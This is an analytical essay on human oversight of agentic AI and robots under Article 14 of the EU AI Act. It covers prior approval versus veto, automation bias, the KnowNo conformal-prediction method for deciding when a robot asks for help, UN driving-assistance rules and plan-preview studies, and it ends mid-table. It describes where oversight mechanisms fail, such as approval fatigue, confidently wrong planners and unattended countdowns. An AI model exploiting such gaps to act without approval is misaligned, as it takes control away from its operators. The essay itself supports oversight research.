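Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use the running example of a software agent that handles dozens of a research leader's messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the point of having the agent, while checking broad patterns later would miss harms that have already happened. They propose that, before the agent starts, the person in charge set an agenda of rules, constraints, values, and conditions under which the agent must hand a case back. The agent then acts within the agenda, and afterwards the person inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round.

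They match this scheme to paragraph 4. Records that people can read against the agenda help them understand and monitor the system under (a). An agenda written as reasons helps them interpret its output under (c). Being able to change the agenda, tripwires and automatic hand-offs help them override and stop the system under (d) and (e). For a robot, the agenda might forbid the arm to enter a certain zone and require it to ask before touching any open container. Machinery law already has a similar rule that self-evolving control systems must stay within a defined task and movement space.

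Limits set in advance cannot do everything that paragraph 4(d) requires, because a rule written beforehand is not a decision about the particular situation that arises later. Baum and colleagues accept this and present advance oversight as a complement to live intervention. Their argument is also somewhat weaker for robots, because a planner that hands over one skill at a time has a natural stopping point before each, whereas a mail agent produces a stream of small acts with no obvious place to interrupt. They also confine their account of responsibility to a single person who directs the agent and leave institutions to later work, so it does not yet cover hospitals or grid companies.

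*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the concern that paragraph 4 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents. This concern applies to all of these approaches. Baum and colleagues have a similar concern, and would postpone any high-risk deployment that needs advance oversight if current technology cannot support that oversight.

### Can anyone "reverse" a physical act?

None of these authors argues that a person must approve everything a high-risk system does. Some do give approval a large role. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes control software for robots and matches Article 14 to an interface with three modes: approval, takeover and forced stop. It reports that the software blocked 100% of the relevant actions when no human override came. That is useful engineering, but it offers no argument that the law requires the approval mode. (It also gets the scope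 wrong, claiming that the first category of Annex III covers autonomous systems in physical environments. That category is biometrics.)

The best legal argument comes from Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the firm Wardyński & Partners, in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. It runs as follows:

1. Paragraph 4(d) mentions a power to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and a power to disregard, override or reverse its output.
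2. If every system had to offer both, the Act would ban AI systems whose outputs are irreversible. Many high-risk systems have such outputs, including some medical devices and infrastructure systems. One of the two powers must therefore be enough.
3. Where nobody can disregard, override or reverse the output, the only power left is to decide against using the system, and that decision has to come before the effects.
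4. Nobody can decide about a case they do not know of, so the overseer has to see each individual case beforehand.

Wojdyło illustrates this with software that monitors several thousand students in an exam and removes those it catches cheating. A person should have enough time to examine each case before the student is removed. A surgical cut is a stronger example, because an exam board could at least let the student retake the exam.

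The Act's definition of an AI system treats outputs as things like recommendations or decisions "that can influence physical or virtual environments". So when a surgical robot's planner produces a plan, the plan is the output and the cut is its effect. A surgeon can disregard the plan only if there is time between the plan and the cut. If the arm moves as soon as the planner has finished, the surgeon can only repair the wound afterwards.

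However, the argument shows only that the operator needs a chance to refuse beforehand, not that the robot must wait for approval. Wojdyło classes his strict version as human-on-the-loop oversight. A countdown with a cancel button would arguably give the operator the same chance, even if the robot made its cut while the surgeon had turned away to deal with a bleed. A provider could argue that the paragraph requires only that the surgeon be able to object, and that the surgeon was able to. But a provider who could foresee that surgeons turn away would have trouble calling this effective oversight, especially if waiting would have had no drawback.

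It is also unclear how much a "particular situation" covers. If the surgeon decides at the start that the robot is suitable for this patient, that is a decision to use the system in a particular situation, and perhaps it covers every cut that follows. Whether it does should depend on what the surgeon could know at the time. If the path is fixed and visible, approving the start means approving the cuts. If the planner works out each cut during the operation, the surgeon approved the procedure before the dangerous cuts were planned, and Wojdyło's fourth step applies again to each new cut.

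### What weighs against prior approval

A provider seeking to avoid the measures in paragraph 4 would most obviously rely on its opening words, "as appropriate and proportionate". Wojdyło takes proportionality to determine how intense the oversight should be, so a low-risk system might need only occasional checks. He takes appropriateness to mean fitting the measures to the kind of system, so the power to refuse its use may be unnecessary where people can easily undo the effects. He warns against using either word to drop a measure simply because it is inconvenient, and he accepts that real oversight will make some systems slower. That seems right for a planned cut, where a few seconds rarely matter, but it would be a poor answer for a system whose whole benefit is speed.

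Some actions happen too fast for a person to approve them first. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking. A person can still set the brake's sensitivity or trigger distance in advance. Here the purpose in paragraph 2 counts strongly against prior approval, because waiting for it would increase the risk that oversight is supposed to reduce. Wojdyło concedes that checking each case beforehand may be very difficult in systems that manage critical infrastructure.

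Prior approval can make sense for some of a robot's actions and not for others. Suppose a robot in a substation detects overheating and trips a breaker. Waiting for approval might let a fire start, so limits set in advance and a later review make more sense. An hour later, the robot proposes to close the breaker again. Nothing is overheating by then, and someone may be working on the line. Reopening the breaker would not undo an electrocution. Paragraph 4(d) supports prior approval much more strongly in the second case, though the word "reverse" applies to both.

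The explicit rule in paragraph 5 is another argument against a general duty of prior approval. The legislature evidently knew how to write a rule that nothing happens until people have confirmed it, and it wrote one only for remote biometric identification, "in addition" to the other measures. It also had the 2020 White Paper's example of prior validation to draw on. This makes it very hard to read paragraph 4 as requiring approval of every action. Paragraph 5 is weaker evidence about particular cases. It adds a fixed requirement of two people for every identification, whatever the circumstances, which is compatible with a duty to involve one person beforehand where the circumstances of a robot's action call for it.

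Article 14 therefore probably requires giving the operator a real opportunity to decide beforehand whether the robot acts only when four conditions are all met: the action could seriously hurt someone, the harm could not be undone, the operator could not have foreseen the action when starting the task, and there is time to ask. Making the robot wait for approval is the safest way to provide that opportunity, and it may be the only effective way if the operator has other work to do. In other cases, the text leaves providers free to rely on supervision, limits and a good stop function.

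### What follows from naming automation bias

Paragraph 4(b) requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system proposes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they found no explanation for this choice in the legislative history.

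The paragraph applies "in particular" to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. A robot that shows an operator its plan and asks for approval is such a system. A provider who adds a confirmation step therefore also takes on a problem that the legislature expressly warned about, and cannot treat the operator's approval as sufficient on its own.

It is less clear what the provider must do about this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of notification and just put a sentence about over-reliance in the manual. They argue that more is required, because paragraph 1 makes effectiveness the legal standard, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective. On their reading, if awareness proves insufficient, providers would have to take proportionate, evidence-based steps that reduce the bias. This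 goes beyond the literal words "remain aware", but without it the clause would have very little effect. Experiments are needed to show which measures work, and a later section discusses this question.

A breach could bring a substantial fine, but proving one may be difficult. One bad approval will rarely be enough, since an attentive person can also make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the information given to overseers or look at time stamps for signs of inattention. An operator who approved two hundred plans in two seconds each would struggle to show they had paid attention. Proof is harder still in fields such as hiring, where people disagree about the correct decision. With robots, the correct decision is often easier to establish because it can depend on a physical fact, such as whether the bottle was open.

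The Act does not mention the opposite error, in which people reject good proposals. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this could reflect a preference for accepting human mistakes more readily than a shift of decisions to machines. They also note that this preference may push providers towards designs that encourage needless refusals, and that the deployer will bear the consequences. A needless refusal usually causes delay when the robot is at rest, but during an operation it could harm the patient.

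### How the duties divide between provider and deployer

| Provision | Who | Duty | For a robot with a confirmation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Provider | Identify, estimate and mitigate risks throughout the system's life | Find the actions that remain dangerous despite other safeguards |
| Article 13(3)(d) | Provider | Describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use | State which actions wait, and what the operator should check |
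| Article 14 | Provider | Make effective oversight possible | Build the step, the display and the stop, or specify measures for the deployer |
| Article 26(1) | Deployer | Use the system according to the instructions | Keep the step switched on and follow the procedure |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Choose operators who understand the plan and may reject it |

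No sentence in the Act directly tells deployers to oversee their high-risk systems. Read literally, Article 26(2) might determine only who does the overseeing if the deployer chooses to have any, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Wojdyło calls the drafting an essential defect but rejects the literal reading. He argues that deployers must apply the oversight measures because the instructions for use must describe them and deployers must follow those instructions. He also points to Article 27, which requires certain deployers to describe how they implement oversight and so presupposes that they do.

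His reading is persuasive, but it makes the deployer's duty depend heavily on what the provider wrote. If the instructions for a surgical robot require approval before each cut, a hospital that disables the step to save time breaches its duty under Article 26(1) to follow them. But the hospital can hardly breach that duty by not adding an approval step that the instructions leave out. The Act also doesn't expressly require that a system be unable to run unsupervised, whereas machinery law requires this of autonomous mobile machines that need supervision.

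The most important word in Article 26(2) is "authority". Fink describes civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them, which she calls setting the human up for failure. An operator who may press "reject" but must justify every rejection to a manager is in much the same position. The deployer also controls the operator's workload and surroundings, which both affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 and conclude that deployers, too, must enable operators to be aware of this bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. The Act does not state this, but it would be odd if deployers had no responsibility for the effects of the work pace they set.

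A deployer that writes its own limits for a robot could also take on the provider's obligations, because Article 25 imposes them on anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system. According to Baum and colleagues, it remains open whether setting an agenda for an agent counts as such a modification. Choosing among options that the provider offers presumably does not. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

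### Why Article 22 of the GDPR is a poor guide

People who expect the AI Act to require a human decision are often thinking of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing" of their personal data, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Baum and Laux think its wording naturally calls for a human in the loop, and that a person who approves everything without thinking could satisfy it. Article 14 requires that the person be able to oversee the system effectively. A well-placed supervisor who takes no part in individual decisions might meet that standard where someone who approves without thinking would not.

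In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions even though a person at the lender had the formal power to decide on the loan. The test was whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's rules on automation bias and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

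The GDPR rule is irrelevant to most robots, because an action such as lifting a bottle is not a decision about a person based on their data. It may be relevant to a security robot that refuses someone entry. SCHUFA interprets a different text with a different purpose, so it is at most a hint about Article 14. Still, a provider who plans to defend a confirmation step by citing the operator's formal power to refuse would be relying on an argument that failed in that case.

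### No court has decided

Article 14 does not apply yet, and no court has ruled on whether it ever requires prior approval. There is also little official guidance. The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and later guidelines will cover how to comply with the requirements. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published nothing specific on AI agents, and that the official help desk described its thinking on them as "only preliminary". The technical standard on human oversight was then still a draft.

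Bauer argues that if anything settles whether the human fallback is real before late 2027, it will be contracts. A hospital buying a surgical robot can require in the purchase contract that the arm stay still until the surgeon has approved the cut, without waiting for the Court of Justice. The contract can also specify what the surgeon must be able to see before approving.

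## Deciding which actions must wait for a person

A contract that requires a robot to wait for approval must specify which movements the requirement covers. The store-room robot makes dozens of movements to clear one bench, and only a few could hurt anyone. The most defensible arrangement for such a robot combines a fixed list of hazardous actions that always wait with a rule that, for everything else, the robot requests approval only when its planner is uncertain. Builders can choose from three other rules, each of which suits some robots better.

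### Five rules for when to ask

Suppose the bench holds three boxes, a tray and the open bottle, and the robot uses five skills on each object: navigate, approach, grasp, deliver and verify. That makes 25 actions, of which grasping the bottle matters most.

**The operator approves the whole plan once.** This requires one decision and lets the operator see how the steps fit together. Some dangers appear only in the sequence, such as stacking a box where the bottle will go next. But the operator decides before the robot has examined anything up close, and the plan may change later. The rule suits short tasks in a room where nothing else moves.

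**Approving every action** lets the operator decide with the latest information each time, but most of the 25 requests concern nothing dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The rule still makes sense during a new robot's first days, or for a short task in which every step is dangerous, such as a series of surgical cuts.

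**Only listed hazardous actions need approval.** Someone lists in advance the actions that could do serious harm, and the software holds those until a person approves them. Requests are few, and a tester can check the list line by line. However, the list contains only the hazards that somebody thought of, and the software has to recognise a listed action when it comes up. If the camera software records an open bottle as a box, a rule about open bottles won't apply. It helps to list the actions that don't need approval instead. For example, the robot may move sealed boxes it recognises, but must wait for approval to do anything else. It then also waits when the software cannot identify an object, although it will still move an object the software misidentifies as a sealed box.

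**The robot asks when it is unsure.** This rule catches ambiguities that nobody listed, for example when the technician says "put the tray away" and there are two shelves for trays. The robot also asks less often as its planner improves. However, it will not ask when it is confident but wrong.

The robot can count down and then act unless someone presses a cancel button. This keeps work moving when the operator has nothing to add, but it protects nobody if the operator is away.

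### The levels of automation

Engineers have compared such rules since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in a report on remotely controlled undersea machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. The table paraphrases their version and adds the five rules.

| Level | What the machine does | Which rule works this way |
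|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Ask when unsure, in the cases where the robot asks |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Whole plan; every action; listed actions |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Delay with veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Unlisted actions, and steps the robot is sure about, if it reports them |
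| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | |

Three of the five rules fall at level 5 of the scale, but they differ in how much one approval covers. The scale doesn't measure that, so it doesn't help a builder choose among them. It also has no level for a robot that decides case by case whether to ask or act, as the fourth rule requires.

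The more useful idea in the 2000 paper is to rate automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. The store-room robot gathers and analyses information almost entirely by itself, and carries out movements by itself. A confirmation step lowers automation only in selecting the action, so it does not correct errors in the analysis, such as an open bottle recorded as closed.

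Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advise designers to judge a level of automation first by its effects on the person, such as workload and complacency, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The last criterion supports sorting actions by how serious a mistake would be, as does the legal argument that oversight should scale with risk.

### How a robot can work out when to ask

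The fourth rule needs a definition of "unsure". A builder could simply ask the language model whether it is certain, but the answer gives no control over how often the robot goes wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo that does give such control. They took conformal prediction, an existing statistical technique, and by their account were the first to apply it to planning with language models. It works as follows:

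1. The language model receives a text that describes the objects in view, the instruction and a few examples. It writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The software asks the model which letter is correct and reads the probability the model assigns to each one. (Comparing single letters avoids a distortion, since the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.)
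3. The software discards every option whose probability falls below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks, and the person picks one of the remaining options or halts the robot. If the right choice is E, the person supplies the missing action.

The builder sets the threshold using calibration cases, which are sample situations where someone has marked the correct option. Each case's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. The builder chooses a tolerated error rate, ε, and sorts the N scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), with the position rounded up to a whole number.

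### A worked example

For example, a builder might have 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, both invented numbers. The builder uses the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.8, an option stays when one minus its probability is at most 0.8, so its probability must be at least 0.2.

The technician now says "put the bottle away", and the model produces these probabilities:

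| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the bottle to the chemicals shelf | 0.55 | Yes |
| Put the bottle in the waste bin | 0.30 | Yes |
| Leave the bottle and clear the rest | 0.10 | No |
| The two other options together | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which one the technician wants. If the model had given the shelf 0.85 and the bin 0.10, only the shelf would have remained, and the robot would have acted without asking.

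The 90% figure holds because the new situation is effectively a hundredth case from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. If all 100 scores are ordered from lowest to highest, the score of the new case's correct option is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. In 90 of those ranks it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the correct option stays on the list at least 90% of the time.

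This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Accuracy only helps keep the number of options small. A poor model gives low probabilities to correct answers, which raises the scores and the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks a person more often.

However, the 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the builder has only one. With 99 cases, about one set in a hundred would give a true rate below roughly 82%. Ren and colleagues address this by using 400 cases and a stricter target, so that 99% of calibration sets would give at least the promised rate.

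In a task with several steps, the steps are not independent cases, because what the robot faces at each step depends on what it did earlier. The method therefore treats the whole task as one case and scores it by the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability. The resulting threshold applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the complete sequence.

### What the experiments found

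In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls according to ambiguous instructions. Some used an odd word for an object, some said "a few blocks", and some asked for a block "next to" a bowl, meaning a particular side. The target success rate was 85%, and each method had 200 trials for each type of ambiguity. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. The main alternative also used the model's probabilities but did not calibrate them. It added options in order until their combined probability reached a fixed level. KnowNo's advantage grew as the instructions became more ambiguous, and at some success levels it needed up to 24% less human help.

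The researchers then tried two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, but the language model knew only some of those tastes. The other worked in an office kitchen, where one of its tasks was to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there were two bowls, one plastic and one metal.

| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
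| Toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Uncalibrated rival | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Uncalibrated rival | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking for help nearly doubled the completion rate in the toy food test, a strong result for a method that doesn't require retraining the model. But the robot asked at least once in 92% of those trials, so when instructions are this ambiguous, a robot that asks when unsure will ask in almost every trial. A quarter of the tasks still fail by design.

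In the kitchen test, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of cases, above the target, but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee does not cover what happens after the robot has chosen. The method compensates for a weaker planner by asking a person for help more often. With OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, in a run without the physical robot, it still met the target for correct plans but asked for help in 86% of cases.

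### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the robot can execute the chosen action, and that the person answers correctly, as was always the case in their experiments. In the store room, the assumption about the text is the most likely to fail. If the text wrongly describes a bottle as closed, conformal prediction measures the planner's uncertainty about what to do with a closed bottle, which may be zero.

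The argument about ranks no longer holds when the setting changes. Suppose the builder calibrates the robot in a kitchen and then sends it to a hospital, where the containers, labels and instructions are different. The correct option's score is no longer equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places. If the model now gives the correct option less than 0.2 in 30 cases out of 100, the true rate is 70%, while the software still uses the threshold that was meant to give 90%. Replacing the language model has the same effect, because the old scores came from the old model. The builder should recalibrate after either change, using cases from the room where the robot will work.

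Even in a familiar setting, the guarantee is an average over all situations, dangerous and harmless alike. If open containers appear in 5% of cases, a robot with a 10% error target could be wrong in every one of those cases and still meet the target. A builder can calibrate separately on the dangerous cases, but an error rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 of them. With only 99, the formula points to the 100th score in a list of 99, which does not exist, so the software has to keep every option and the robot always asks.

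Labelling 999 cases is manageable, since Ren and colleagues labelled 400 multi-step examples in about four hours. It is harder to find 999 cases with dangerous objects that resemble what the hospital will put on its benches.

The method handles ambiguity well, but these limits make it a poor safeguard against rare, severe harm. The robot checks what someone meant when the planner is unsure, but a hazardous action should wait for a person even when the planner is sure.

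### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the number of requests or to use inputs besides text. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed score with one that a small neural network calculates from the geometry of the scene, the meaning of the objects and signals from the model. The software ran on a palm-sized computer mounted on a wheeled robot and drawing less than 30 watts, so a store-room robot would not need a remote server to calculate such a score.

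*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model planner itself with conformal prediction in mind, so that fewer options survive the threshold. In its experiments, this consistently produced shorter lists of options and fewer requests for human help than the comparison methods.

Shortening the robot's lists of options usefully reduces the number of requests, but if the error target stays the same, it may also turn some harmless halts into wrong movements. When the correct option is missing from a list of two, the robot asks and the person can halt it, but when the list contains only one wrong option, the robot carries it out without asking. Builders comparing methods that shorten the lists should therefore count wrong movements separately from halts.

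*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) moves the check closer to the physical action. The software samples several possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then evaluates these outcomes against the task and the current observation, and conformal prediction determines which actions remain as candidates. This could help with the bottle, because the vision-language model has more information than a list of object names, but only if the prediction shows the spill.

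All three systems build on conformal prediction, so none of them refutes the 2023 result. They reduce the number of requests or make them better informed, but the standard guarantee still requires calibration cases that resemble the robot's actual work.

### How driver assistance moved from confirmation to veto

Car regulators have already had to decide between approval and veto for a machine that moves among people. UN Regulation No. 171 sets approval requirements for driver assistance systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. A manoeuvre, in its terms, is a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. The original text, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), distinguishes three kinds:

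- **Driver-initiated:** the driver orders the manoeuvre without any prompt from the system.
- **Driver-confirmed:** the system proposes the manoeuvre and may not start it unless the driver confirms.
- **System-initiated:** the system gives the driver sufficient notice to react and then starts by itself.

The second kind is level 5 on the scale of automation and the third is close to level 6. The rules for driver-confirmed manoeuvres are a good model for a robot's confirmation step. The system must have a justifiable reason to propose a manoeuvre, show a specific visual signal and give the driver enough time to confirm. Even after confirmation, it must not start the manoeuvre if something obstructs the path or the reason for the manoeuvre no longer applies.

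The original version left the detailed rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, a later amendment removed references to these manoeuvres to prevent misinterpretation. A new version, the 01 series of amendments, added the missing rules. It became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months without an objection from any country that applies the regulation, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

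That version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), requires the system to give the driver enough time to reject an announced manoeuvre with an easily reached control. After a rejection, the system may not try the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. It also may not start a manoeuvre within seven seconds of telling the driver to look at the road. System-initiated manoeuvres were allowed only on motorways, and only while the system required hands on the wheel.

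The 01 series also added a check that the driver has looked in the appropriate direction shortly before a driver-confirmed manoeuvre. It weakened the duty to recheck the road after confirmation, from a flat prohibition on starting the manoeuvre to a duty to aim not to start it. The gaze check is worth copying in a robot, but the weaker duty is not, because a robot arm at rest can nearly always take the time to recheck.

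The next version, the 02 series, extends system-initiated manoeuvres to other roads and to periods when the system does not ask for hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports its adoption. If the same six-month objection period applies, it should become binding around the turn of the year. A car may then start overtaking without confirmation on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel, or on any road, including city streets, with hands on the wheel, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group.

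The regulators thus replaced confirmation with notice and a veto in more and more places, and relied on driver monitoring to compensate for the missing confirmation. ETSC objects that a camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether the driver is paying attention. Norway warned that the extensions could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, but did not say whether such evidence existed.

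According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, the Dutch authorities said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the company's driver assistance software "without any relevant incidents". This is mildly reassuring about the system as a whole, but the figure does not separate out manoeuvres the car started by itself, and the article notes that nobody explained what counted as a relevant incident.

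A veto is also easier to justify for a moving car than for a store-room robot. A car that waits too long for an answer misses its exit or gets stuck behind a slow lorry, whereas the robot can wait by the bench. The driver is also seated in front of a camera, while the technician may be on another floor. A builder who wants to replace approval with a countdown should therefore first show that the operator will be present and watching.

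### Sorting the store-room robot's actions

Sorting a robot's actions can start with those that become more dangerous if delayed, which must never wait for a person. The software should then block actions outside the robot's defined task. Any remaining action should wait if a mistake could injure someone or cause an irreparable loss. All others can go ahead, with a question to a person when the planner's confidence is low.

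The table assumes that the manufacturer has included moving open containers in the defined task. If not, the open bottle belongs in the blocked group.

| Action | Does it wait for approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping, or moving away from a person | Never | Waiting would add to the danger |
| Setting down upright a bottle it already holds | Never | This brings the robot to a safe state |
| Looking at the bench from another angle | No | The arm touches nothing |
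| Driving with an empty gripper inside the permitted area | No | Separate safety equipment stops it for people |
| Moving a recognised sealed box to a shelf | Only if the planner is unsure | Someone can carry the box back |
| Putting a box in the waste | Yes | Nobody may be able to recover the contents |
| Moving the tray | Yes | It may hold needles or sharp instruments |
| Picking up any bottle | Yes, before the gripper closes | It may be open, whatever the software has recorded |
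| Pouring, mixing or wiping up a spill | Blocked | These are outside the defined task |

The entry for bottles deliberately covers both open and closed ones. If it covered only open bottles, the operator would not be asked about an open bottle that the camera software mistook for a closed one. The broader rule will cause some unnecessary requests about closed bottles. In a room where the robot moves two hundred sealed bottles a day, there would be too many of these requests, and the builder would need a separate sensor that reliably detects a cap before letting the robot move closed bottles without confirmation. The entry for sealed boxes also depends on recognition, but the software is less likely to confuse a bottle with a carton than an open bottle with a closed one. The builder should test that before relying on it.

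The robot may make extra requests when the planner is uncertain, but it must never skip a required one because the planner is confident. If the model assigns 0.99 to "carry the bottle to the chemicals shelf", conformal prediction leaves only that option, but the robot still waits for confirmation because bottles are on the list. If conformal prediction leaves two possible shelves for a sealed box, the robot asks which one the technician meant, even though boxes are not on the list. The two requests need different screens because the technician is approving a hazardous action in the first case and clarifying an instruction in the second.

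No action in the table has a countdown after which the robot proceeds on its own. A harmless action can go ahead while the technician is away, and a dangerous one should wait until the technician returns. A countdown would needlessly delay harmless actions and let dangerous ones go ahead with no one watching.

Of the 25 actions on the example bench, only picking up the tray and picking up the bottle would need approval. Each approval should cover the grasp, the route and the destination, because a robot that asked again halfway would be holding an open bottle while it waited. If the chosen shelf is full, the robot should set the bottle down upright on the nearest clear surface, then request a new approval.

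## Showing the operator the plan and keeping the approval valid

When the store-room robot asks to pick up the bottle, the technician can judge only what the screen shows. Approval is of little use unless the robot then does what the technician saw and the room has not changed in any way that matters. A good screen for this request shows a short list of steps and a live picture of the bench with the arm's path drawn over it. The software gate between the planner and the controllers should then tie the approval to particular commands, let it expire, and recheck the scene before the arm moves.

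### What an operator can see in each display

| Display | Errors the operator can catch | Errors the operator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of steps | A missing, needless or misplaced step; the wrong object or shelf | A collision on the way; an open bottle recorded as closed |
| Drawn path | A route that passes too close to a shelf or a chair | The space the elbow and the load take up; a poor grip |
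| Simulation | Objects that tip, fall or land in the wrong place | Anything the cameras missed or the software mislabelled |
| Overlay on the real scene | A conflict with real objects, including ones the software missed | How an object will behave when the gripper touches it |

A list of steps helps the operator catch faults in a plan's logic. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans that five small language models had written for 71 instructions. All five models left out prerequisites, added needless actions and put steps in the wrong order. The largest had 3 billion parameters, so a current planner should make far fewer errors. One automatic repair method in the same tests produced more ordering errors than the original plans had, which is another reason to show the operator the plan after any repairs.

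*ReachVox* (2025) compared ways of displaying a robot arm's movement in virtual reality. One drew the arm as connected line segments, and another filled the space with semi-transparent copies of the whole robot. In a pilot with six people, the copies helped participants judge how much room the arm needed, but they also cluttered the view and covered important parts of the task. The researchers left the copies out of the main study.

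An animation avoids much of this clutter because it shows one ghostly robot at a time. *ERUPT* (2025), a toolkit for extended-reality headsets, lets the user place virtual obstacles that the planner must avoid, walk around a virtual robot as it plays back the planned motion, and then send the motion to the real arm. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a similar preview in which a blue arm turns red if the target is infeasible or hard to reach. Its team previewed movements in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which they would have lost if the robot had fallen while climbing out of a car.

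A simulation with realistic physics also shows what happens to the objects. In *SHRIMP*, the user can see whether a bowl released at the edge of a bin drops in or falls off the side. But the planner and the simulation get their object positions from the same camera. If the store-room robot worked this way and its software recorded the open bottle as closed, the bottle would be closed in the simulation too, and the technician would see a delivery with no spill.

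An overlay on the real scene doesn't have this weakness, because the technician sees the actual bottle behind the drawn path. A live camera picture can give a technician on another floor much the same benefit if it is sharp enough to show a missing cap.

### What the user studies found

The evidence for previews is strongest for detecting collisions. *ROS2MR* (2026) reports an experiment by Rosen and colleagues in which 32 participants judged whether a planned arm movement would hit something. They were more accurate and finished sooner with a mixed-reality headset than with a desktop display. This supports drawing the path over the real bench, but the experiment did not test whether doing so helps people catch other errors, such as the robot choosing the wrong bottle.

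In the *SHRIMP* study, 35 people planned a tabletop task for a two-armed robot, such as setting a table. Each person tried three versions of the tool:

- The first showed no plan, so the user could only reword the instruction.
- The second showed the main steps but did not let the user open or edit them.
- The third let the user open each step, play it separately and change its details.

Participants felt more in control with the third version than with the first (a mean score of 3.50 against 3.15) and found the robot more transparent (4.77 against 4.34). Seeing the main steps without being able to edit them made no significant difference to either score. But the third version's workload score was higher than the second's (37.9 against 29.9).

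Task success did not differ significantly between the versions. Operators who feel in control may therefore not catch more errors, so satisfaction scores are not good evidence that a confirmation step works. All three versions included the simulation, so the study can't show how much the simulation helped. Participants also had up to ten minutes and ran the simulation between four and eight times on average, which is much more effort than a technician will put into one bottle.

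*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024) found that feasibility varied widely among plans made by people who used a plan display. Eight participants used the display to check their work or guide repairs, and their plans averaged 3.6 out of 4 for feasibility. Others relied heavily on it but could not fix the errors, and their plans averaged 0.5. The groups were small and based on how participants used the display, so the display may not have caused the difference. Still, a screen for approving plans should let the operator reject a plan without knowing how to repair it.

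The largest of these studies, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), concerns software agents. In it, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. Depending on the group, participants could edit the plan, approve or change each action, do both, or do neither. The table gives the results for the 63 people who could do neither but still said whether they trusted the plan to work.

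| Task | The assistant's plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs with the correct outcome |
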